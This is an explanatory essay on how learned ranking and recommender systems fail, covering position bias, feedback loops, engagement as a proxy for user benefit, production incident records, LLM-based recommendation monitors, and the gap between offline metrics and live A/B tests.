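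*On the Factory Floor* gives an example of two models that predict the same click rates for good ads in high positions. One was trained on many good ads in high positions and attributes their clicks to position. The other was also trained on good ads in low positions and correctly attributes the clicks to relevance. After deployment, the first model will probably show fewer ads, because it assigns no value to useful ads lower on the page.

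People may click on the first result because they trust the search engine, so position affects whether they click on a result as well as whether they see it. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that invalid clicks and malicious traffic may also distort automatic estimates of the effect of position. It instead used fixed weights based on the share of clicks at each position, from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. This is more stable, but if better results tend to be higher up, some of their clicks reflect quality, and the method may attribute all of them to position. It would then underestimate how often people see the lower results, which does more harm than overestimating it. Tests of bias correction on search logs from Baidu, the Chinese search company, have had mixed results.

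### When a ranker learns from its own rankings

Companies retrain their rankers on new user behaviour that earlier rankings helped to produce, which creates a feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the simplest form of this loop, in which the system makes recommendations, records the responses, adds them to its data and retrains.

Imagine two videos competing for the same displays. By luck, one starts with 52% of them, a lead of 2 percentage points over an even share. Call the lead x. A simple rule for each round of retraining is

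new x = g · x + b

The number g measures how strongly the retrained ranker responds to the existing lead, and b is the effect of any real difference in quality. If the videos are equally good, b is zero, and a video with 52% of the displays gets about 52% of the clicks. If the ranker then allocates displays in proportion to clicks, g is 1. If it gives the leader a better position, and therefore more than its share of attention, g is above 1. If it ranks videos by clicks per view, g is close to 0.

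| | g = 0.5, equally good | g = 1.5, equally good | g = 1.5, leading video slightly worse (b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Round 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| Round 3 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 4.38 |

Between equally good videos, a lead fades if g is between 0 and 1 and grows if g is above 1. (It cannot grow forever, because nobody can have more than all the displays.)

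If the videos differ in quality, the lead stays constant when it equals b/(1 − g). When g is between 0 and 1, the lead settles at that value wherever it started, so quality decides the outcome. When g is above 1, that value becomes a threshold, which is 1 percentage point in the last column. A worse video that starts with a lead of 2 points pulls further ahead, while one that starts with a lead of 0.8 points falls back and loses. The final order then depends partly on luck in the first few hours, and reading the code would not reveal this.

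*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) applies the same equation, with 1 + k in place of g, to a different part of the loop, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing. Interest grows without limit if k is above 0, settles if k is between −2 and 0, and swings more and more widely if k is below −2.

They also simulated 5,000 rounds in which a recommender showed a user five of 100 items to choose from. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its selection to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them.

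These results depend heavily on how users respond. Jiang and colleagues assumed that each click or failure to click pushes interest further in some direction, which built runaway interest into the simulation. A person who gets bored after the tenth cooking video would have a negative k, and their interest would settle. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so it is hard to know which case applies. They also treated items as independent and modeled only one user at a time.

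The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them. If a share e of displays goes to the two videos at random, the lead in the earlier example is multiplied by (1 − e) · g each round. With g = 1.5, more than a third of the displays would have to be random before one video's early lead over an equally good one faded, which few companies would accept. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests a less wasteful version that concentrates exploration where the model's predictions are least certain. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items. In their simulation, though, a small amount of randomness made matters worse, because it led the recommender to the items with the fastest-growing appeal.

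Later simulations suggest that the effects vary. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, modelled periodic retraining with data from online shops and music streaming. As simulated users followed more recommendations, each person's choices could become more varied while overall demand often concentrated on popular items. Both can happen if, for example, a shop persuades everybody to try the same ten new products, because each customer then buys a wider range of things and those ten products take a larger share of sales. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the same combination under most of the recommenders it tested, but only some of them made customers more alike. A company that checked only the variety in individual feeds could therefore miss a feedback loop that was pushing small sellers out of the market.

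Feedback can also increase the differences between equally accurate models. Two copies of an ad ranker choose slightly different ads, and each trains on the responses to its own choices, so the copies become more different. According to *On the Factory Floor*, an experimental model's apparent gains may disappear for this sort of reason when engineers retrain and deploy it.

### More engagement, less benefit

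A ranker can avoid all these problems, predict engagement perfectly, and still give people something they do not want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could happen even at a company that cared only about its users' welfare.

Their example is a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has a considered preference, which weighs the value of an item against other uses of the time, and an impulse, which simply wants the next item. When the impulse is active, the user carries on without thinking. Four numbers describe the situation:

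- v is the average value of an item to the user's considered self.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items, the user wants to be there and gains v − W from each. After that, the user gets nothing from the content but stays for as long as the impulse lasts, an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

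items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The chance p raises the number of items and lowers the benefit. Users know roughly what a visit is worth to them, so they stay away if the benefit would be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
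| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that selected content to maximise engagement would choose p = 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it went slightly further, its most active users would quit without warning.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. Suppose p stays at 0 and the company finds content that holds people's considered interest for longer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8. Users again consume 5 items on average, but their net benefit is 10, compared with 1 in the previous case. A company that records only session length cannot tell the two cases apart. An A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned users, would not help if session length were its only measure, because both changes would show the same increase from 2 items to 5.

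Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content must be more moreish (it leaves people wanting more), or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. Padding is an example of the second fault, as when someone has to watch a series of long instructional videos to learn a task that one short video could have explained. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Engagement may therefore be a reasonable objective for some kinds of content in an app and a poor one for others.

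The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the considered preference as the real one, which some would dispute, since people may say they want documentaries because it sounds better. It also assumes that users can judge in advance whether a visit is worthwhile. If they underestimate their impulses, they might keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, and the company would not get the warning that a sudden departure provides. Finally, the model assumes that content stays the same on average throughout a session, whereas a real ranker tends to put its strongest items first.

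The main remedy is to survey users. A company could do this after sessions of different lengths to see whether satisfaction rises with time spent. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay, because in the model the unwanted part of a session depends only on p. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, so they are better suited to checking an objective than to ranking every post. Minimising regret would be a poor objective on its own, because a person who never opens the app has no regret. Field experiments have measured gaps between what engagement-based feeds show people and what those people say they want.

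### Would better engineering fix it?

One could object that these are ordinary engineering errors with impressive names. A hotel ranker that places hotels lower for offering discounts lacks a requirement, and a ranker that uses raw clicks without correction has a measurement error described in textbooks. Hand-written software can have the same faults. On this view, learning poses no special problem, and companies need better specifications and explicit constraints.

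The objection works well against underspecification when someone knows what the requirement is. Google's ad engineers, for example, constrain their model so that its predictions match real click rates within chosen parts of the data, which also makes retrained copies more alike. But they cannot list every requirement beforehand. A programmer who writes a price formula has to decide what a lower price should do, but a learned ranker acquires some response to price, photographs, distance and thousands of other inputs whether or not anybody has considered them. D'Amour and colleagues often found little relation between a model's results on different stress tests (tests designed to probe one behaviour), so a ranker that handles discounts correctly might still respond badly to a new photograph.

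Position bias is an engineering problem that a better specification would not solve, because "put the most relevant result first" is already clear. The company may be unable to tell from its existing records whether users clicked a result because of its relevance or its position, so it has to collect new data by moving results around. This makes the page slightly worse for some users, and the company has to keep doing it as the app changes. A manager could easily cancel the swaps as a waste of clicks without causing any visible failure.

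Engineers can only partly fix feedback loops this way. They can correct for exposure, explore, and limit how often one item appears, and in the two-video example they could calculate how much exploration they needed. In a real system, they would have to estimate the loop's strength while it was running, and they cannot directly observe whether users' own tastes are changing. Calculation also cannot settle how much exposure a new or unpopular item deserves.

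The objection is weakest when the ranker optimises a proxy objective. The ranker in Kleinberg and colleagues' model meets its specification exactly, and its predictions may be perfect. Limiting sessions to three items would prevent some of the regretted viewing, but it would also cut short the sessions that benefited people most. A better objective would solve the problem, but the company would first have to measure benefit, which its behavioural records do not contain. Until the company asked its users, or they began to leave, the ranking would appear to be improving on the company's own figures.

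## Records of faults in production systems

Explaining one incident shows that a fault can happen, but not how common it is. Finding out how common it is requires collecting many faults from the same kind of system and sorting them by cause. A few companies have published such collections, though these usually include only faults that somebody noticed.

### Outages in one Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. It draws on almost 15 years of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage to explain what went wrong. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it, and delivers the models to the systems that use them.

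Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed across many computers that have to work together. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gave the shares as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems".

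The two shares may overlap, so between 30% and 60% of the outages had neither kind of cause. McGlohon, a Google engineer, named some typical causes, including poorly checked releases, overloaded servers, and unexpected interactions between systems. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction* lists common training failures, from missing data to faulty hardware, all of which also occur in ordinary data pipelines.

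These figures suggest that learned systems mostly fail in ordinary ways. But they describe outages, and a ranker that returns a badly ordered list on time may never cause one. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, acknowledged that model quality is hard to monitor, so "many incidents are detected first in public". If a company's alarms respond mainly to crashes and missed deadlines, its postmortems will mostly cover those failures.

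Papasian and Underwood also worked in the part of Google that keeps such pipelines running, so they knew the systems well, but they were classifying failures in their own field. Their count covers only one pipeline, and it is now dated because it stops in 2020.

### A table that stopped updating

A count of outages can miss faults like one in the Google Play app store. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide for engineers, mentions a data table there that had not been updated for six months. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

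Zinkevich does not say what the table contained. Suppose it listed how many people had installed each app in the past week, and the nightly job that updated it stopped running. The ranker would still find numbers in the table, so it would report no error. The numbers would be nearly right on the first day, but after a few months a game that had gone out of fashion would still have its old high figure, and a newly popular one would have a low figure or none.

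Each time engineers retrained the model on recent behaviour, the old figures would predict installs a little less well, and the model would partly compensate by relying more on its other inputs. If the 2% loss built up evenly over six months, it came to about a third of a percent a month, which the effect of a school holiday or a popular new game could easily hide. If every user was getting rankings based on the same old table, engineers would also have had nothing to compare the results with.

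A hand-written list of the week's most installed apps would probably have revealed the fault sooner, because it would have shown the same apps for months. The learned ranker adapted, which made the fault less damaging but harder to detect.

This makes it hard to divide faults into machine-learning faults and ordinary ones. A stopped update job is an ordinary software fault, and someone counting root causes would probably classify it that way. But it may have lasted as long as it did because a learned model was compensating for it.

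Training-serving skew arises when the data used in training differ from the data used in live ranking. Zinkevich warns that this can happen even when both read from the same table, because the table may change between the two reads. A stale table does not cause skew if both read the same old figures.

In an invented example, an app store shows users equal numbers of two kinds of new app on Monday. On Friday, engineers build the training data by looking up each app's number of reviews.

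| | Rising app | Static app |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on Monday, when users see the app | 100 | 100 |
| Share of viewers who install it | 8% | 2% |
| Reviews on Friday, when engineers build the training data | 400 | 100 |
| Prediction on the Friday data, by a model trained on them | 8% | 2% |
| The same model's live prediction for similar apps next Monday | 2% | 2% |
| Live prediction by a model trained on Monday's counts | 5% | 5% |

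The model trained on Friday's counts learns to predict low install rates for apps with 100 reviews. The following Monday, all the new apps have 100 reviews, so the model predicts a 2% install rate for each, although on average 5% of viewers would install them. It would rank them all below an older app with an install rate of 3%.

An engineer who tested both models on the stored Friday records would choose the faulty one. It predicts both rates perfectly on those records because its inputs include reviews that people wrote after the installs it is predicting. The sound model can only predict the average.

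Zinkevich's main remedy is to record the values the ranker used at the moment of ranking and train on those. He reports that YouTube's home page switched to this method, and that quality improved significantly and the code became simpler. Recording even a small share of requests lets engineers check whether the training data match the live data. They can also run the same example through the model in training and in live use, and the scores should match.

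His guide describes another ranking fault with an ordinary cause. Google Plus, the company's former social network, had a page called What's Hot, whose pipeline dropped older posts because the page was for fresh ones. Engineers copied that pipeline for the main stream. The software ran correctly there too, but it kept dropping older posts, which still mattered in the main stream.

### Looking for bad recommendations directly

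In 2026, several companies described systems that look for bad recommendations without waiting for an outage or a complaint. These systems use a large language model to review what the recommender showed and flag anything that looks wrong.

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe one such system at the American retailer Target. It has run every four hours for more than six months. In each run it samples products, looks up what the shop recommends beside them, and has the judge score each recommendation from 1 to 10. The score depends on the purpose of the recommendation, because a good substitute for a coffee maker is another coffee maker, while a good companion is a packet of filters. A score of 3 or lower triggers an alert. For example, the shop recommended nappies and oven cleaner beside a flavoured beer, and each scored 1.

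The alerts led engineers to two defects. In one panel of related items, low scores clustered among slow-selling products in a few categories. The engineers traced these scores to a statistical error in collaborative filtering, a method that recommends products based on the behaviour of many shoppers. The problem could easily have gone unnoticed in the shop's overall click and sales figures because so few people looked at those products.

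The other defect was in backfill, the items the software adds to fill out a list. For a children's board book, the main source supplied books from the same series, but the backfill added an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel.

Target compared its old algorithms with a newer set on 99 products, and the share of recommendations that triggered alerts fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. However, the old algorithms made 995 recommendations and the new ones only 348. The number that triggered alerts therefore fell from about 414 to 34, but the number of acceptable recommendations also fell, from about 581 to 314. Nesen and colleagues say the lists differ in length by design. Shoppers may well prefer a shorter list with fewer poor recommendations, but the result comes from the same judge that raised the alerts, and Target has not yet measured the effect on sales.

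The judge makes many mistakes on individual items. In a test set that people had labelled, about 18 of every 100 recommendations were bad. The version Target uses flagged about 20 of every 100, but only 11 of those were bad, so it missed about 7 bad recommendations and wrongly flagged about 9 good ones.

A judge this unreliable can still identify a broken category. At the error rates in the test, a category with 10 bad recommendations in every 100 would produce about 16 alerts, and one with 60 would produce about 40. But this works only if the judge's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across categories. Target's judge is given only product titles, so it might give low scores to a whole category of vaguely titled products even if the recommendations are good.

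Small changes to a judge can also have large effects. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions they had adjusted for another model, the chance that it would score a good recommendation above a bad one fell from 84% to 53%, barely above the 50% expected from random scoring.

Target also compares each run with the previous week, and the previous week with the past month, because a judge or a recommender may change without warning. These comparisons catch sudden drops and gradual declines, but they miss defects older than the monitor, which are already part of the baseline. Only the fixed alert threshold can reveal those. Target did not report how long either of its two defects had existed before the monitor detected it.

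### From a bad list to its cause

It is harder to find the cause of a bad list than to detect one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Agent*, studied this problem in the shop run by Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They examined the rules that adjust the ranker's list afterwards, such as limits on how many similar products appear close together, rather than the ranker itself.

If three similar shoes appear among the top six products, the software may have failed to detect that they are alike. Or it may have detected the similarity but used out-of-date product groups, a badly set threshold, or too high a limit on repetition. These faults look the same to the shopper but require different repairs.

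In one real list, three nearly identical handheld massagers appeared in positions 7, 12 and 13. The rule against repetition worked by category, so it missed them because the catalogue had filed them separately as massage hammers, manual massagers and fitness massage tools. The system attributed the repetition to this split, and the categories could be merged or rearranged.

In another case, five similar pairs of trousers appeared in positions 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The rules covered only two adjacent positions at a time, so they missed the repetition because other items separated the trousers. The proposed fix was a tighter limit across the whole session.

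Both rules ran as written, and they may have been good rules originally. Sellers keep adding products and changing titles and prices, so old categories and thresholds gradually stop fitting. An engineer investigating the problem might find that no release caused it.

Yang and colleagues also compared the judge with human inspectors on 500 cases. The inspectors found 36 bad cases (7%). The judge flagged 142, and reviewers confirmed 95% of those, or about 135 (27% of all cases).

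One explanation is that people miss most of the repetition when they read hundreds of lists. Another is that reviewers who have been shown a flaw reject lists they would otherwise have passed. Probably both play a part. The fault rate depends heavily on who reviews the lists and how strict they are, so comparing rates from different companies requires knowing both.

In a month-long live test, orders rose by 0.7% among users whose lists followed the adjusted rules. This gives some outside support for the repairs taken together, but it does not confirm any particular diagnosis.

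In *AURA*, Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026) tried to trace bad recommendations to the ranker itself at two Disney streaming services, one for families and one for a general audience. A language model judged about 100,000 sessions from each service and marked 19.5% of the family sessions and 4.1% of the general ones as bad. The judging instructions differed between the services, so these rates do not show that the family service was worse. Other language models then sorted the bad sessions into categories and searched the recommender's code for possible causes.

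The most common complaint on both services was that titles did not match the viewer's taste in genre, which accounted for nearly half the bad sessions. The proposed cause on the family service was a ranker that gave too much weight to popularity, so worldwide hits crowded out what each viewer liked. The proposed cause on the general service was weak demographic filtering, which let titles unsuitable for a viewer's age into some profiles.

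Kim and colleagues call these causes hypotheses. They tried to repair only the genre problem, testing two changes to the general service designed to make the ranker compare a viewer's genre history with the genre of each title. On stored data, neither change improved the ranking for the 1,911 sessions it was meant to help. The diagnosis may have been wrong, the changes may have been poor, or the stored data may have been unable to show an improvement. They did not report a comparable test of the popularity or age-filtering explanations.

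The judge's verdicts also call for caution. A later stage of the analysis flagged 250 of the family sessions marked as bad as probable mistakes by the judge. A panel of three language models reviewed about 200 sessions from each service, and its verdicts matched the judge's on 96% of the family sample and 88% of the general one. But no person has yet audited the diagnoses, and some of the judging and some of the checking used the same model family, which could inflate the agreement. In an early run, the software cited 904 sessions that did not exist. The team has since added a check that removes invented session numbers.

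Some of the genre mismatches may not be faults, since a streaming service may deliberately promote a new release to people who rarely watch that kind of film.

The size of a category is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Only 76 of the 4,154 bad sessions on the general service involved titles unsuitable for the viewer's age. A rule that kept only categories with at least 5% of the bad sessions would have discarded this category, so the team made an exception for problems that affect safety.

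### What gets into the record

Two larger collections of incidents come from systems built on language models. They do not cover ranking, so their percentages should not be applied to feeds or shops, but they show how much the rules for collecting incidents affect the findings.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, in systems that combine several AI components. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

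The case closest to ranking involved a document search that supplied material to a language model. The search turned each document and each question into a list of numbers, then returned the documents whose numbers were most similar to the question's. A scheduled job switched to a newer model for producing the documents' numbers but kept the old one for the questions. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search returned the closest matches however poor they were, so it supplied as many documents as before, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. This went on for nine days, until a user's complaint led someone to investigate.

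In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model when a request comes in. Most of those were timeouts or cases where the engine ran out of resources. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of all the incidents before customers reported them.

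Microsoft's collection consists of failures that are easy to see, which may partly explain why this result looks much more reassuring than 4.2 days. All 156 incidents had an error code, usually the one for an internal server error. A system that promptly returns a wrong answer sends a code for success. Claude's top-k bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable word but still produced fluent text, would probably not have appeared in such a collection. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out less severe incidents and acknowledge that this may bias the results.

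Silent failures made up about half of Paul and Nandy's incidents but more than 99% of the undetected time, if the other incidents were all crashes. About 76 incidents were silent, and at 4.2 days each they went unnoticed for a total of about 320 days. At 12 minutes per crash, the other 74 would have gone unnoticed for a total of about 15 hours.

A count of outages in the Google pipeline also gives an overloaded server that engineers fix within an hour the same weight as a fault that lasts for months. The finding that most outages had ordinary causes may be correct, but it doesn't show which faults affected users for longest.

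The average of 4.2 days is probably still too low, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, which excludes faults that nobody has noticed or explained. The Play table was out of date for six months, and Facebook's demotion bug existed for more than two years before its effects became noticeable. Those cases are memorable partly because they lasted so long, so they do not give a typical figure either. The recommender studies suggest that even a known fault can persist for weeks. At Kuaishou, it used to take two to three weeks to inspect lists by hand, find the cause and change a rule.

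Most of the causes that engineers have confirmed are in the data and rules around the model, such as an update that stopped or a faulty statistic. Preferences that a ranker has learned, such as the excessive weight on popularity at Disney, are still only suspected causes. As with the incidents that companies explained in public, this may be partly because faults in data and rules are easier to isolate.

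Introducing faults deliberately is one way to avoid counting only those that somebody noticed. Paul and Nandy did this in a test system with six components, using 23 kinds of fault and running each 100 times. Because they knew how many faults they had introduced, they could calculate the share their checks caught, which was 73% for silent failures. That figure applies to one small system under controlled conditions. The teams at Target, Disney and Kuaishou did not report a similar test, so they can say how many of their alerts were right but not how many faults they missed.

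## Offline scores compared with live tests

Before releasing a new ranker, a company usually scores several candidates on stored records with an offline metric, then runs the most promising ones in an A/B test with real users. The online shop in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) selected its search rankers with the offline metric NDCG, then gave each version 5% of search traffic for two weeks. It based its conclusions about clicks and purchases on that live test.

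### What NDCG measures

NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, rewards a ranker for putting the items people wanted near the top. Each item in a stored search has a label y, which is higher the more the user wanted it. The formula divides each label by a number that grows with the item's position j, then adds up the results:

DCG = Σ y / log₂(1 + j)

NDCG is this total divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. For example, a shopper searches for kettles, buys a steel one (label 3), adds a glass one to the basket without buying it (label 1), and ignores a plastic one (label 0).

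| Order | Calculation | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, glass, plastic | 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 | 3.63 | 1.00 |
| Steel, plastic, glass | 3/1 + 0/1.585 + 1/2 | 3.50 | 0.96 |
| Glass, steel, plastic | 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 | 2.89 | 0.80 |
| Plastic, steel, glass | 0/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 | 2.39 | 0.66 |

A swap at the top of the list lowers the score by 0.20, compared with only 0.04 for a swap at the bottom. Engineers average the score over many searches, sometimes millions.

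The labels used in offline tests usually come from what people did with the lists an earlier ranker showed them. If a shop stocked a better kettle that the old ranker never displayed, that kettle has no label, and putting it first doesn't raise a new ranker's offline score.

### Whether higher scores bring better results

In *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez drew lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com. They compared models that had already succeeded in live trials with proposed replacements. For each pair, they plotted the replacement's gain on an offline metric against its gain on a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. Motohashi (2019) reproduces their description of the method in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. Data Science Central's *Surprise* gives the correlation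 as −0.1, so a bigger offline gain did not predict a bigger business gain.

The data seem to consist of 23 such pairs, or 46 models. With so few pairs, sampling error alone makes the result compatible with any correlation from about −0.4 to 0.3, which includes a modest positive relationship. Most of the replacements also scored better offline than the models they were meant to replace, so the comparison provides little evidence about clearly worse models, which offline tests are supposed to weed out.

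Bernardi and his colleagues suggested several reasons for the weak link between offline scores and live results. A product may have little left to gain, and some customers find very accurate predictions unsettling. A model can also become too good at a proxy objective. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked on these to compare them, but they ended up with too many near-identical choices, and bookings suffered. A more accurate model can do worse in a live test if it takes longer to run. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%.

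The last reason is that two good models mostly agree. In an example from Motohashi's slides, one model is right 80% of the time, and its replacement corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two models differ in only 15% of cases, so a trial that includes everyone compares identical pages in the other 85%. Booking.com therefore designed trials that counted only cases where the models disagreed.

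Amazon's results were much more encouraging. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankers by interleaving, a live test that merges two rankers' lists into one and counts what shoppers buy from each. For the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference, the best offline metrics, including NDCG, agreed with the live test on the better ranker 97% of the time.

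That is compatible with Booking.com's finding, because choosing the better of two rankers is easier than predicting how much better it is. Amazon's offline labels and live measure also both counted purchases. When Wang and colleagues replaced those labels with estimated purchase probabilities, corrected for position bias, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. An offline metric can evidently work very well, but a company has to check its own metric against live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a live experiment run for this purpose at the German online shop OTTO.

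The relationship between offline scores and live results may change between rounds of testing. In one experiment described in *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), an 18.2% offline gain in the second round came with a 3.6% fall in the value of live sales. By the seventh round, a 41.6% offline gain came with a 9.2% rise.

### Airbnb and the price of a room

Engineers at Airbnb noticed that guests tended to book places cheaper than the median price in their search results (Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*). They expected guests to prefer the cheaper of two otherwise equal places, but could not tell whether their neural network had learned this, so they set out to enforce that preference in its rankings.

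Their first version took price out of the network and subtracted a separate price term from the final score:

score = network(everything except price) − tanh(w · P + b)

Here P is the logarithm of the listing's price relative to a typical price, and the model learns w and b during training. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1 without changing the order. With the learned value of w, a higher price always lowered the score. In a live test, the average price in search results fell by 5.7%, as intended, but bookings also fell by 1.5%.

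Haldar and colleagues concluded that price means little on its own. The same high price may be reasonable for a large house by the sea but absurd for a small room by a motorway, and a separate price term applies equally to both. NDCG had also fallen on both the training and test data, so in this case the offline score correctly indicated a problem.

The second version let price interact with the other inputs. The engineers fed negative price into the network and squared the weights on every path from it to the score, so that no weight could reverse its effect. Bookings fell by 1.6%. The team decided that always requiring a lower score for a higher price was too strict.

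The third version only hinted at the rule. The network normally learned from pairs of listings, one that a guest had booked and one that the guest had not. The engineers added a second lesson about which of the two was cheaper:

total loss = α · booking loss + (1 − α) · price loss

A smaller α makes the ranker favour low prices more strongly. The team lowered α as far as they could while keeping NDCG level with the existing ranker's, so the change appeared harmless on stored data. In the live test, bookings fell by 0.67%.

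They explained that the offline test only reordered results that had ranked near the top in the logs, whereas in live use the new ranker scored every available listing. If the old ranker had put a cheap, shabby flat in 400th place, the offline test would not have included it, so the new ranker could move it onto the first page without lowering the offline NDCG score.

The engineers then took individual searches and varied each listing's price while holding everything else constant. The original network already gave lower scores to higher prices, which was the property they had been trying to impose. They now thought it failed to account for the right price for a particular trip. The gap between displayed and booked prices was much larger in less popular cities, and they suspected that the network had learned a balance of price and quality suited to the places that accounted for most bookings.

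The new network estimates an ideal listing for each search and ranks real listings by their distance from it. Bookings rose by 0.6% and average prices fell by 2.3%, although the network was not designed to lower prices. A higher price no longer always lowered a listing's score.

The gain does not prove the explanation about less popular cities, because the new design changed much more than how the ranker treated price. Haldar and colleagues raised that doubt themselves. But the three failures are good evidence that a reasonable rule can make a ranker worse, which matters because such rules are the usual remedy for underspecification. Bookings are only a proxy for what guests want, though a booking, unlike a click, costs the guest money.

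### Correcting for position at Baidu

Correcting for position bias should improve a ranker trained on clicks, and in simulations it usually does. Researchers got an unusual chance to test several such corrections on data from a real service when Baidu released records of 1.2 billion searches, plus about 7,000 queries for which experts had rated the results from 0 to 4.

Baidu's original experiment found that four methods of correcting for position bias did no better overall than ignoring it. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* that a random order scored higher than every ranker in that experiment, so the experiment had some other problem. They removed placeholder documents, which made up about a fifth of the data, re-estimated the position bias, and trained rankers with and without correction under the same conditions.

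Correction improved click prediction for every method that predicts a click probability for each result. It did not consistently improve the order as the experts judged it, and any gains were small. Other choices made a much bigger difference, such as whether the ranker learned from whole lists or one result at a time. When the researchers trained language models from scratch, the best one used no correction and scored 8.48 on DCG over the top ten results, against 7.45 and 7.80 for two corrected versions. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, ranked results better than every smaller network they trained on clicks.

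Hager and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that Baidu's users have no position bias, because four estimation methods all showed a strong bias. They found several other explanations plausible. The rankers learned from the top ten results, but the experts had rated documents drawn from the top thousand. Airbnb had a similar problem with logs that covered only the top of the list. Fewer than 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also want different things from a search.

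Both scores are offline, and nobody tried the corrected rankers on Baidu's users, so the study doesn't show which score was right. In an earlier live test on a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues found that correcting position bias helped. At Baidu, though, a team would have called the correction a success if it had checked only click prediction and dropped it if it had checked only expert ratings.

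### Finding the cause of a gap

When a ranker does well offline but badly live, suggesting reasons is easier than testing them. The news recommender in *ZoRRO* (2026) ranked articles best offline but lost that advantage with readers, and its developers could only suggest causes, such as a greater reliance on recent articles.

*Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) describes a delivery marketplace's model for predicting whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 4.3% lower live than offline. The developers suspected two causes: the training data were three months old by the time of the live test, and the software that prepared the model's inputs offline might not have matched the live software.

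The engineers rebuilt the test data for the live period in two ways, once with the inputs the live system had recorded and once with inputs prepared offline from the previous day's data. AUC was 1.80% below their baseline with the recorded inputs and 2.45% above it with the offline inputs. This 4.25% difference makes up almost the whole gap. Both tests covered the same period and differed only in the source of the inputs, so old training data could not explain the difference. Later work cut the gap to 0.76%.

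*USDB* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, frequently saw large offline gains turn into losses in A/B tests, and that a main cause was training-serving skew in users' histories. Records of some actions arrive late, so the live ranker may not have them.

LinkedIn's engineers scored the same feed sessions offline and live to find differences between the two. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that this exposed many bugs in the live system. The team also found that AUC scores were too high when an offline test left out many of the posts users had ignored.

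Some offline predictions are more reliable because fewer steps separate the change from the result being measured. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), engineers replayed stored requests to test a rule for when to fetch shopping results. The replay predicted almost exactly how often the rule would fetch them, since the rule alone decides that. Its predictions for clicks were noisier because several later stages also affect what people see.

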